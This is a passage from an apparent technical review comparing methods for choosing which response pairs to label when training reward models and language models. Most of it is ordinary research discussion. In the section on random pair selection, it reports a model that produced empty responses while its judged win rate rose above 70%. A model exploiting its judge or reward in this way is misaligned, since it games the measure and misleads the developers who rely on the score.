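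Gleave and Irving wanted the same saving for language models. They used data other researchers had collected, in which people chose between summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward models were copies of a single language model with 417 million parameters. They gave each copy a new, randomly set final layer, then trained the whole network on its own random half of the labels. They drew 16 random pairs of summaries at a time and used a rule to choose which pair's label to reveal, until they had 4,096 labels.

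None of three selection rules did significantly better than random choice over five runs, either on new Reddit posts or on news articles. The infomax rule picked the pair with the highest variance in the choice probability. A form of Thompson sampling drew one network at random and took the item that this network scored highest. Uncertainty sampling picked the pair with a predicted answer closest to 50:50.

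Uncertainty sampling may have failed because it picked many real ties. The other two rules rely on the disagreement between networks instead. Gleave and Irving tested whether this disagreement predicts the ensemble's error on each pair. They trained a model on all the human labels and used it in place of the rater, so that they knew the true probability of every answer. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three networks and reached at most 0.36, with 42 networks. They attribute this mainly to the ensemble, whose members all start from the same pretrained model. This lets the members learn from few labels but also makes them too similar to disagree where their error is high.

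A correlation of 0.36 is weak, but it should still help a little. If both quantities are roughly normal, the most uncertain of 16 pairs lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in estimated uncertainty, so its actual error is about 0.36 × 1.77 = 0.64 standard deviations above the mean. Random choice would give zero, and a perfect estimate 1.77. The experiment could easily have been too small to detect an improvement of one or two percentage points in accuracy. Even with all 92,858 training labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with the human raters on only 62% of the Reddit test pairs, with a margin of three points over five runs. Guessing gives 50%, so the full dataset adds only about twelve points, and 4,096 random labels had presumably gained some of those already.

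### A tenfold saving with a simulated rater

Dwaracherla and colleagues gave their rules many more pairs to choose from. A small language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, which make 4,950 pairs. The rater was simulated by a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro, whose answers followed the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner's reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks that took Gemini Nano's features as input, and training left Gemini Nano unchanged. To measure progress, the researchers used the learned reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to a new prompt, then calculated how often the simulated rater would prefer that response to an ordinary one.

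They compared double Thompson sampling with infomax, passive sampling (two random responses) and Boltzmann exploration. Boltzmann exploration draws each response with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is its predicted reward and a small τ favours the highest scores. It was the best of the rules they tried that don't use an uncertainty estimate. Double Thompson sampling beat all three, and needed only about a tenth as many queries to reach the level that passive sampling reached after 30,000. At $1.30 per human comparison, the price mentioned at the beginning, needing 27,000 fewer labels would save about $35,000.

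Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that it collected information that didn't help to find good responses. Brochu and colleagues make the same objection to learning the whole valuation. As in 2007, the measure favours the winning method, because the win rate depends only on the response that the reward model ranks first. Infomax might have scored better on a test of how well each model orders all 100 responses.

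The tenfold figure probably overstates the practical benefit. All the learning curves level off, and on a nearly flat curve a small difference in win rate corresponds to a large difference in queries. The software also kept only the latest 3,200 comparisons for training, so a passive learner with 30,000 answers could no longer use most of them. This made extra random labels less valuable than they would normally be.

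The simulated rater gave the same answer to a repeated question only 62% of the time on average, which corresponds to answers splitting about three to one on a typical pair. That is not unusually consistent, so noise alone can't explain why selection worked here and failed on the Reddit summaries. But the simulation was unrealistic because every answer came from one fixed reward function, with exactly the kind of noise the learner assumed.

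The ensemble's uncertainty was also better than a single network's. The ensemble and an ordinary reward model did about equally well at predicting single answers, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several answers jointly. Joint predictions test whether a model can distinguish noise in the answers from its own lack of knowledge. If every network in an ensemble gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, two answers about that pair should agree half the time. If half the networks give one option a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the average prediction for a single answer is still 50%, but two answers should agree 82% of the time. Gleave and Irving's ensemble also gave accurate probabilities for single answers, but that accuracy is weak evidence of whether the disagreements among its networks are useful.

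### D-optimal design against seven alternatives

Shen and colleagues tested eight rules with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Public reward models, which they call "golden", supplied the labels in place of people. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gives 22,500 pairs of responses to the same prompt. Each rule chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a random 20,000 of these.

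They measured how well the learned model ranks 500 responses to the same prompt, and the golden score of the response it ranks first. These measures cover both goals described in earlier sections. D-optimal design, which picks the set of pairs that most reduces the joint uncertainty about the model's weights, did best on both. Its results also varied less between runs than those of the other rules. Smaller batches improved its results further, and retraining took only a few minutes, so a developer could retrain often.

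D-optimal design did better with the factor p(1 − p) than without it, so avoiding obvious answers helped. It also beat BatchBALD, a version of BALD that selects whole batches and has nearly the same goal. To calculate uncertainty, D-optimal design treats everything below the network's last layer as fixed and applies a formula to the last layer's weights, whereas BatchBALD needs a probability distribution for the whole network. Shen and colleagues suggest that the simpler calculation is more robust because it depends on fewer assumptions.

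D-optimal design also beat uncertainty sampling and its opposite, which picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system for building preference datasets, nevertheless introduces two rules that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality.

In a further experiment, the rules could also pair responses to different prompts. Every rule became more efficient, and uncertainty sampling improved most, probably because two responses to the same prompt with nearly equal rewards are often similar, so comparing them reveals little. Responses to different prompts can be equally good and still have very different features. But the gain might be smaller with human raters. A golden reward model scores each response separately, so comparing across prompts is no harder for it. A person would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good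 explanation of a tax form, and people answer less consistently when options differ in every respect.

### Human labels and a simpler model

Zhao and Jun used human labels from a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful or harmless of two responses. They kept the features of a 2-billion-parameter model fixed and trained only a linear final layer. They used the rules to choose 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs, each with a different split into training and test pairs.

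Their own rule favours pairs whose better response is still in doubt. Training on the pairs it selected gave the best predictions of the held-out choices, ahead of random selection. D-optimal design did well early but then had trouble improving. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first and eventually came close to their rule. This order makes sense because the model's early estimates of which pairs are close are unreliable, so it is better to start by covering many features. Focusing on close pairs helps more later, once the obvious ones are settled.

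Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal design not using the labels it collects. However, the formula they list includes the factor p(1 − p), which is computed from the current model and so depends on the labels. But if the predicted differences are small, this factor stays near 0.25 for every pair, and the labels hardly affect which pairs are chosen.

They also built an artificial example to test a second method of their own, which plans queries in rounds. Of its 100 pairs, described by 15 features, 60 had a clear winner and 40 were close. The close pairs differed from one another mainly along one shared combination of features. Uncertainty sampling used its queries on the close pairs, so it learned little about other combinations and left many of the pairs with a clear winner unsettled. It did far worse than every other rule, including random choice. Close pairs are therefore worth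 asking about only if they give information about different combinations of features.

Zhao and Jun tested whether better predictions also lead to better responses by having each reward model pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger public reward models judged the picks. Zhao and Jun's rule for choosing close pairs beat all five alternatives at each of three budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was one of the smaller leads, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

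### The same rule with different raters

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) comes closest to separating the effects of the labels, the uncertainty estimate and the selection rule. Zhou and Biyik trained small reward networks on 12 control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk or a robotic hand twirl a pen. After eight initial labels, the software selected 60 pairs for labelling from a pool of 150,000. A simulated rater answered according to the task's true reward and made mistakes on roughly 5 to 15% of pairs.

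Zhou and Biyik selected queries by mutual information, which requires a set of plausible models. They produced these models in five ways, including one of their own that updates a Gaussian distribution over 200 combinations of the network's weights after each answer. For each way, the table shows how much the score improved when queries were selected rather than random. The score measures how well the model predicts new choices, averaged over the 60 queries.

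| Source of the plausible models | Gain over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random draws of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Zhou and Biyik's own method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

With the same rule and the same kind of rater, the gain from selecting queries ranged from none to substantial, but the model that gained the most was not the best one. Zhou and Biyik's method scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble when both used selected queries, and about 0.16 higher when both used random queries, as calculated from the figures in the table. Replacing the ensemble therefore helped more than choosing its queries well.

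The selection rule also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik selected queries by the variance or entropy of the predicted choice, the two best methods no longer did better than with random queries. Mutual information was the most efficient rule overall, followed by variance and then entropy.

Zhou and Biyik then replaced the simulated rater with crowd workers' labels, on 12 tasks with five runs each. None of the five methods did better with selected queries than with random ones, and none predicted the choices well. They think the workers had different preferences, which a model of a single rater can't represent. The methods and the rule were the same as before, so the labels are the most likely cause, though the set of labelled pairs presumably changed too.

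### When a biased AI judge supplies the labels

A developer who can't afford many human labels may add cheaper ones from a language model that acts as a judge. Checking the judge on a random sample can miss errors that matter under active selection. Suppose the judge scores long answers too high on coding questions and short answers too high in casual chat. In a random sample the two errors might cancel, and the judge would look accurate. If the selection rule then picks mostly coding questions, the reward model learns to give long answers higher scores.

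Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, deal with it by estimating the human reward and the judge's bias together. With one weight for each, the information that a set of judge labels provides about the human reward is

A − C²/D

Here A is the apparent information about the reward, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much the two are mixed up. If thorough answers are always longer, a judge's choice of the thorough answer could equally reflect a bias towards length. With A = D = 1 and C = 0.8, only 0.36 of the apparent information remains. A set of pairs with the same A and D but C = 0.2 would keep 0.96. The rule chooses pairs by the information that remains, and gives more weight to errors in the reward that would change a language model's behaviour.

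They tested it with 17 AI judges on nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous responses from two chatbots. Each test used 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 labels from a judge. In the table, regret measures how much worse a language model would do if it followed the learned reward instead of a reference reward fitted to separate human choices.

| Choice of pairs | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
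|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Adjusted for bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Using entropy to choose near-ties was worse than collecting no new labels. D-optimal design had half the regret of random selection, and the adjustment for bias reduced it slightly further. But the best rule predicted people's choices only 0.05 percentage points better than random selection did. Regret was also measured against an estimated reference.

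The method needs more human labels than its budgets suggest. Du and colleagues first used 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels to learn what each judge's bias looks like, and they don't count these in the budget. In simulations with little data of this kind, their rule did worse than a version that ignored the bias when choosing pairs. The method therefore suits a developer who already has many human labels better than one who is just starting.

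### Labels, uncertainty or rule?

| Study | Source of the labels | Selection compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | People (existing data) | No significant gain |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Simulated rater | About a tenth of the queries |
| Shen and colleagues | Public reward models | D-optimal design better |
| Zhao and Jun | People (existing data) | Their own rule better |
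| Zhou and Biyik | Simulated rater | Better with three of five uncertainty estimates |
| Zhou and Biyik | Crowd workers | No gain |
| Du and colleagues | AI judges and some people | Less regret, almost equal accuracy |

The choice of rule can't explain the biggest disagreement between the results, because the same variance rule, infomax, failed on the Reddit summaries but did very well early on with a simulated rater. Some rules are still worse than others. Selecting near-ties by entropy gave no clear benefit on the summaries or the control tasks and did harm with biased judges. It did well only in Zhao and Jun's test with human labels, and only late in that test.

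Whether people or a simulated rater supplied the labels explains more of the variation in savings. The only tenfold saving came from a simulated rater, and the gains in the control tasks disappeared when people supplied the labels. However, Zhao and Jun did find a gain with human labels.

Zhao and Jun's study and Gleave and Irving's both used existing human choices about text, and they differed most clearly in how they estimated uncertainty. Zhao and Jun used a formula for a linear layer on fixed features, while Gleave and Irving used disagreement within an ensemble of networks that were nearly alike. This is the best single explanation for their different results, although the datasets also differed and a small gain is easier to detect with 50 runs than with five. Gleave and Irving could have separated these causes by using their selection rules to choose pairs for the simulated rater they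 had built, but they report only how well its answers matched the ensemble's uncertainty.

The crowd workers' labels fit this explanation too. If a model assumes a single rater but several people with different tastes answer, its uncertainty estimates will be wrong, so estimates that worked with one set of labels can fail with another. A simulated rater that follows the learner's own choice model avoids this mismatch. The tenfold saving is therefore better evidence of what selection can achieve under favourable conditions than of what developers should expect with paid human raters.

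## Labels saved when the language model is trained as well

A developer who collects preference labels usually wants a better language model, not just a model that scores responses. As the language model is trained, its responses improve, so even pairs drawn at random are better than those it produced at the start. A selection rule then has to beat a random baseline that keeps improving, and two studies from 2026 reached conflicting conclusions about whether it can.

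### Responses from the current model

In *on-policy sampling*, people compare responses from the latest version of the language model, which reinforcement learning researchers call the *policy*. In *offline* training, all the responses come from a model that stays fixed. Suppose the starting model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time. Then about 2% of random pairs compare an excellent answer with an ordinary one. That rises to 18% if training raises the share of excellent answers to 10%, and to half if it raises the share to 50%. The labels become more informative even without a rule for choosing which pairs to label.

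Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a version of this for a simplified language model. If the batches of labels are large enough, each update brings the model closer to its target, so the next batch covers the target better and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. If a learner only sees responses from the starting model, its worst-case error can fall no faster than √(C/n), where n is the number of labels and C measures how poorly the starting model covers the target. C can grow exponentially with the distance between the two models. The fast phase eventually ends because noisy answers in a batch of n leave an error on the order of 1/√n, however good the coverage is. But on-policy sampling removes much of the disadvantage of a poor starting model, so a study that combines it with a selection rule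 has to measure the two gains separately.

### Training without a reward model

Most of the studies in this section use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It fits the language model itself to people's choices. The derivation starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

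where π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models are, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the start. For a given prompt, the model that maximises this expression gives response y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

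r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on that difference. DPO therefore treats β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] as the reward and adjusts the language model to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

Suppose training doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another. With β = 1, the difference in reward is log 4, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer the first response 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, it predicts only 53%.

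DPO avoids training a reward model, but it provides only a single reward for each response, with no measure of its uncertainty. For a selection rule that uses uncertainty, that measure has to come from another source.

### A tenfold saving with variance

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, keeps the reward model and updates it together with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model. The paper compares four versions of the training:

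- *Offline*: the starting model writes all the responses. The researchers fit a reward model to the labels and then train the language model.
- *Periodic*: the same procedure starts again after every 25,600 labels, with new responses from the latest model.
- *Online*: both models change after every 64 labels. The language model writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them at random.
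- *Exploring*: the same as online, except that the rater compares the pair with the highest variance in choice probability across an ensemble of 100 networks.

The win rate is the average probability that the rater prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. The exploring version reached the same win rate with fewer than 20,000 labels as the offline version did with 200,000.

This tenfold saving comes from both updating the model and choosing the pairs. Isolating the effect of choosing the pairs requires comparing the exploring version with the online one. The paper plots both curves and concludes that online learning and exploration each bring a large gain, but it gives a number only for the two together. The periodic version can't help separate the two effects at this point because it doesn't change its language model until it has 25,600 labels.

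Two other changes could be mistaken for an effect of selection. The exploring version scores responses with a larger network instead of a single linear layer, but the researchers found that this network did not improve the other versions. The online and exploring versions also share what the paper calls an *affirmative nudge*. For a pair with predicted probability p that the first response wins, training pushes the first response up in proportion to p − ½ and the second in proportion to ½ − p. These pushes add up to zero, so the nudge adds a small positive amount to both, which makes the pair slightly more probable overall. Without it, the win rate collapsed after some number of batches unless the researchers slowed the learning down. Because both versions have the nudge, it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it does contribute to the tenfold saving over offline training.

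The paper also projects a thousandfold saving, in which a million labels would do the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of the offline and exploring versions, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted separately for each. For the saving to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the exploring version as for the offline one. If it were 1.8 times as large, the projected saving would be about 230. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the 200,000 in the main comparison.

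A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels and calculated the win rates. It is much larger than the Gemma model and the researchers trained it on real human choices, so its preferences are not simple. But its labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the same formula the learner uses to model a rater's choices. The saving with real people could therefore be much smaller, as it was in the control tasks with crowd workers.

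### No advantage over random pairs

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, in which the current model generates new responses throughout training. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and the labels came from three reward models of different quality and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. They compared random pairs with an active rule that first picks the prompts whose responses have the highest entropy, which here means that the model assigns low probability to its own responses on average. From these, the rule picks the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's reward.

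The active rule had no consistent advantage over random choice. The detailed results cover 27 combinations of model, task and judge, with three runs for each rule. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations. It had the higher rate in all six comparisons with judges from the GPT-5 family. The largest gap was on harmlessness with the smallest model, where random choice had a win rate of 85% and the active rule 66%. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random choice.

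Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, because a model can learn to score better with a judge while getting worse at other tasks. In one run, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to write shorter and shorter responses. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate had risen above 70%. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports only win rates and a few sample responses, so its results are less likely to reveal this kind of failure.

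The active rule seemed to prevent some of these collapses, but the evidence is weak. On harmlessness, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points of benchmark accuracy with random pairs and one of the reward models, and 12.4 points with another. With the active rule it lost at most 0.4. But the first average has a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs, as it would if one run lost 28 points and the other two lost almost nothing. On general instructions, accuracy in one setting fell by an average of 9.4 points with the active rule and rose by one point with random choice. In two other settings, it fell by more than nine points with both rules.

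Oh and colleagues suggest that the current model's responses are already so relevant and varied that it learns enough from random pairs, and that a model with strong pretraining needs little steering. Both points also apply to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, so they don't explain why selection helped there.

### Two different rules

The two studies differ in more than their results.

| | *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | Oh and colleagues |
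|---|---|---|
| Language model | One, 9 billion parameters | Four, 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |
| Training | Reward model and reinforcement learning | DPO |
| Selection rule | Highest variance in choice probability | Highest response entropy, then largest reward margin |
| Source of labels | One large reward model | Three reward models and the GPT-5 family |
| Measures | Win rate | Win rate and seven benchmarks |

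The selection rule is the most obvious possible explanation for the negative result. Response entropy measures how varied the model's writing is. A request for a poem has high entropy because there are many ways to write one, even if the model can already predict what kind of poem the rater likes. The reward margin favours pairs that the model already ranks with confidence. Neither quantity measures epistemic uncertainty about the rater's preferences, so the result isn't evidence against maximum variance. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule.

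Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, also found that choosing pairs with a large reward margin was unreliable. It did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random choice on Llama-2-7B. They suggest that it helps at first because the early reward estimates are often wrong, so a large margin may be a large error that a label can correct, but that once the estimates improve, a large margin usually means the model already ranks the pair correctly. Zhao and Jun instead prefer pairs with a small difference in reward.

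Lin and colleagues measure uncertainty from the language model itself. For each response, they calculate the gradient of DPO's reward, which shows how the reward would change with each of the model's parameters. If g is the difference between the gradients of two responses, the score of the pair is

√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

where V is the sum of g gᵀ over the pairs chosen so far. A pair scores highly if learning from it would change the model in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. The square of the score is the variance of the predicted difference from D-optimal design, with gradients as the features and without the factor p(1 − p). The full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so they compress it to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same length, since its size otherwise depends on how long the response is.

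In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the rule chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labelling. Across two tasks and three models, this rule led to higher average rewards than random choice, though in some cases the lead did not last. A public reward model provided both the labels and the final scores. Lin and colleagues expect the rules to perform alike on very noisy data and to differ less on larger models. APO, one of the methods they compared, performed poorly partly because it did not generate new responses from the current model in each round.

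Selection has also helped on problems with correct answers. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics and science questions for four rounds, with 300 labels from GPT-5 in each round. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the methods. The combined rule gives priority to responses with high entropy and pairs whose order is uncertain.

| Model and test | Start | Random | Combined rule | COACT |
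|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school mathematics | 23.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B, competition mathematics | 4.6 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 35.9 | 44.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

The combined rule beat random choice in five of the six rows. This rule and the one Oh and colleagues tested both come from the same work by Muldrew and colleagues. However, Xu and colleagues describe the combined rule as choosing pairs with low confidence, while Oh and colleagues choose pairs with the largest margins. The two studies may therefore have tested nearly opposite rules under a similar name.

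Xu and colleagues conclude that selection matters more for weak models. Their figures fit a slightly different reading, that selection matters when the model has room to improve on the task. On physics, the stronger Qwen model gained more from selection than the Llama model did. On school mathematics, the Qwen model started at 88%, and every method brought it to about 94%.

COACT has the best final score in every row because it uses extra training data, not because it chooses better pairs. It also trains on pairs that nobody has labelled. The model answers each question eight times, and COACT treats the most common answer as the better one if it is common enough. Without these self-labelled pairs and the new questions that COACT generates, the Llama model scored 36.4% on school mathematics, below the combined rule's 39.4%, and it also scored lower on the other two tests.

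A separate reward model may also make a well-chosen label more useful. In DPO, each label trains the language model on one pair. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the reward model also judges pairs that the rater never saw. For every labelled pair, the language model learns from three unlabelled ones, mostly the highest- and lowest-scoring of its sixteen responses. A label that corrects the reward model therefore affects many other judgements. The researchers also tried updating the language model without a reward model, which worked better than offline training but performed well below their online version. If they are right that the reward model made the difference, choosing examples should help less in DPO whatever the selection rule, though nobody has tested both kinds of training with the same rule.

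### Why variance may work here

Maximum variance did badly in 2007, both in simulations and with people, but it did well with the Gemma model. The most plausible explanation is that the rule can only choose among responses the language model has written. When the candidates are slider settings, maximum variance tends to pick ones in remote corners of the space, but a language model rarely writes responses that extreme. If a bizarre kind of response has a probability of one in 10,000, a set of sixteen contains one only 0.16% of the time. The researchers also restricted the model to its five most probable options for each word or piece of a word, which makes strange responses even rarer.

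Training makes the pool of responses better as well as narrower. It moves the language model towards responses with high rewards, much as expected improvement steers a search over sliders towards better settings. The variance rule is then needed only to find out which of several plausible responses is better. Kayal and colleagues' method for finding a favourite restaurant similarly discards poor options after each round and uses variance to choose among the rest.

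This explanation is an inference, and none of these studies tests it. Other differences from 2007 could also be responsible:

- The rule scores the variance of the choice probability, which is low for pairs with an obvious winner. The 2007 rule used the variance of the valuation.
- The goal has changed. The reward model has to rank all sixteen responses well enough to train the language model, and learning about many items is what maximum variance is good at.
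- The rule avoids duplicates. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." If fourteen of sixteen responses are positive and two are neutral, a random pair has the same meaning 77% of the time.

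Researchers could separate these causes by changing only the pool and keeping the reward model, the rater and the number of labels the same. Each of three pools would hold sixteen responses, drawn from the current model, the frozen starting model, or a mixture of models that includes poor ones. In each pool, researchers would compare the variance rule with random choice and with random choice among responses that differ in meaning. If confinement is the cause, the variance rule's advantage should be largest with the current model and should shrink or disappear with the mixture. If the advantage disappears in every pool once random choice avoids duplicates, the rule's main benefit is that it doesn't waste labels on them.

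Existing results fit the explanation but can't confirm it. With a frozen model and 100 responses per prompt, Dwaracherla and colleagues saw the same rule start well and then fall behind. *ActiveUltraFeedback* draws its candidates from 30 models of very different quality, and found that a rule that picks the pair with the widest uncertainty about the rater's answer did worse than two rules that favour a large predicted gap between the responses. Data chosen by the better of those two rules matched or beat standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. But the purpose was also partly different, because a clear contrast between a good and a bad response can be useful for DPO training even if the rater's answer was easy to predict.

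### Responses the model never writes

Neither random selection nor selection by variance can pick a response that the model doesn't produce. If the starting model gives an excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts, sixteen samples will almost never include one, and the labels will only teach the model to choose among mediocre answers.

Some methods therefore change what the model writes. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents DEPO, which adds a bonus to the DPO objective for responses whose features earlier comparisons have not covered well. The bonus grows with √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), where ψ is the difference in features between two responses and V summarises the earlier pairs. *ActiveDPO* uses almost the same measure of uncertainty to filter the model's output, while DEPO uses it to train the model. Like an upper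 confidence bound, the bonus treats a response as better than estimated if little is known about it.

After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DEPO scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, against 36.1 for ordinary online DPO and 40.1 for the best earlier method with an exploration bonus. On prompts like those in training, its win rate was 74.1%, against 72.5% for DPO. The comparisons it collected also covered more directions in feature space. Too much exploration removed the gain in win rate, which fell to 72.4% when Zhang and colleagues doubled the weight of the bonus.

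A bonus can also backfire if the comparisons don't address the uncertainty that produced it. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three responses, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0. An optimistic method may favour the two poor responses because it is unsure how they compare with the good one. If it draws both candidates from the current model, it compares the poor responses with each other. The answer gives no information about the good response, so the bonus stays and the method compares the poor responses again. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, an existing method remains far from the best policy for up to exp(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the largest possible reward. For R/β = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

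Li and Yan's remedy is to draw one response from the current model and the other from the previous version, so that the comparison bears on the difference that matters. Their proofs cover a small set of responses to a single prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried a related mixture, with one response from the previous version and one from the original model, and it did slightly worse than drawing both from the current model (91.7% against 92.5%). They suspect that comparisons with the original model were too easy. This result doesn't settle whether Li and Yan's pairing would help, because the previous version is much closer in quality to the current model than the original is.

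### Choosing pairs before the first label

All of these methods need the labels from one round before they can choose the pairs for the next. Annotation companies often work in large batches, so a developer may have to send out all the pairs at once. The model can't improve until the labels come back, but generating responses is cheap, so the developer can still generate many and send only the most useful pairs to raters.

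Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, work out which pairs those are when DPO follows. For each pair, let g be the gradient of the difference in DPO's reward. A plan D says how often to choose each pair, and Σ is the average of g gᵀ under that plan. After n labels, the errors in the model's parameters have a covariance roughly proportional to Σ⁻¹/n. Some of those errors hardly affect what the model writes, while others affect it a lot. A second matrix, I, measures how strongly the model's output depends on each parameter. Han and colleagues prove that the final model falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

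tr(I Σ⁻¹) / n

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method of estimation can avoid this dependence on the plan. The best plan is the one with the smallest trace.

A small example shows how this differs from D-optimal design. Suppose the model has two parameters, each pair provides information about only one of them, and errors in the first parameter matter nine times as much. If a share q of the labels goes to the first, the trace is

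9/q + 1/(1 − q)

D-optimal design maximises q(1 − q), so it divides the labels equally and the trace is 20. The best division gives three quarters of the labels to the first parameter, and the trace is 16. D-optimal design would need 25% more labels to reach the same trace.

The ideal plan depends on the model that training is supposed to find. Han and colleagues use the starting model instead and prove that this loses little if the two models are close. In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 responses to each, the gap to the best model was 4 to 44% smaller with their plan than with Dope, an existing design method for learning rankings, and 58 to 61% smaller than with a version of ActiveDPO that had to choose all its pairs in one batch. The single batch puts ActiveDPO at a disadvantage, since it normally updates its model between rounds.

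Sampling pairs according to their probability under the starting model, which is much like drawing two responses from it at random, did poorly in the simulations and hardly improved with more labels. The simulated starting model put most of its probability on a few responses, so most comparisons were between the same ones. Oh and colleagues' argument that a model's own responses are varied enough therefore applies only to models whose responses vary.

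Han and colleagues also trained real language models. With GPT-2-large and only 175 labels, their plan led to more positive film reviews at the same distance from the starting model, whether it chose the prompts or the responses. With Pythia-2.8B, they chose 80,400 or 96,480 pairs from a set of 160,800 that people had already labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting models' responses more often than those of models trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs. These budgets are 50% and 60% of the data, so the result doesn't show that the plan saves a large share of the labels. But this is the only experiment in this section that used human choices. The studies that selected pairs while the language model was improving all used labels from reward models or other language models.
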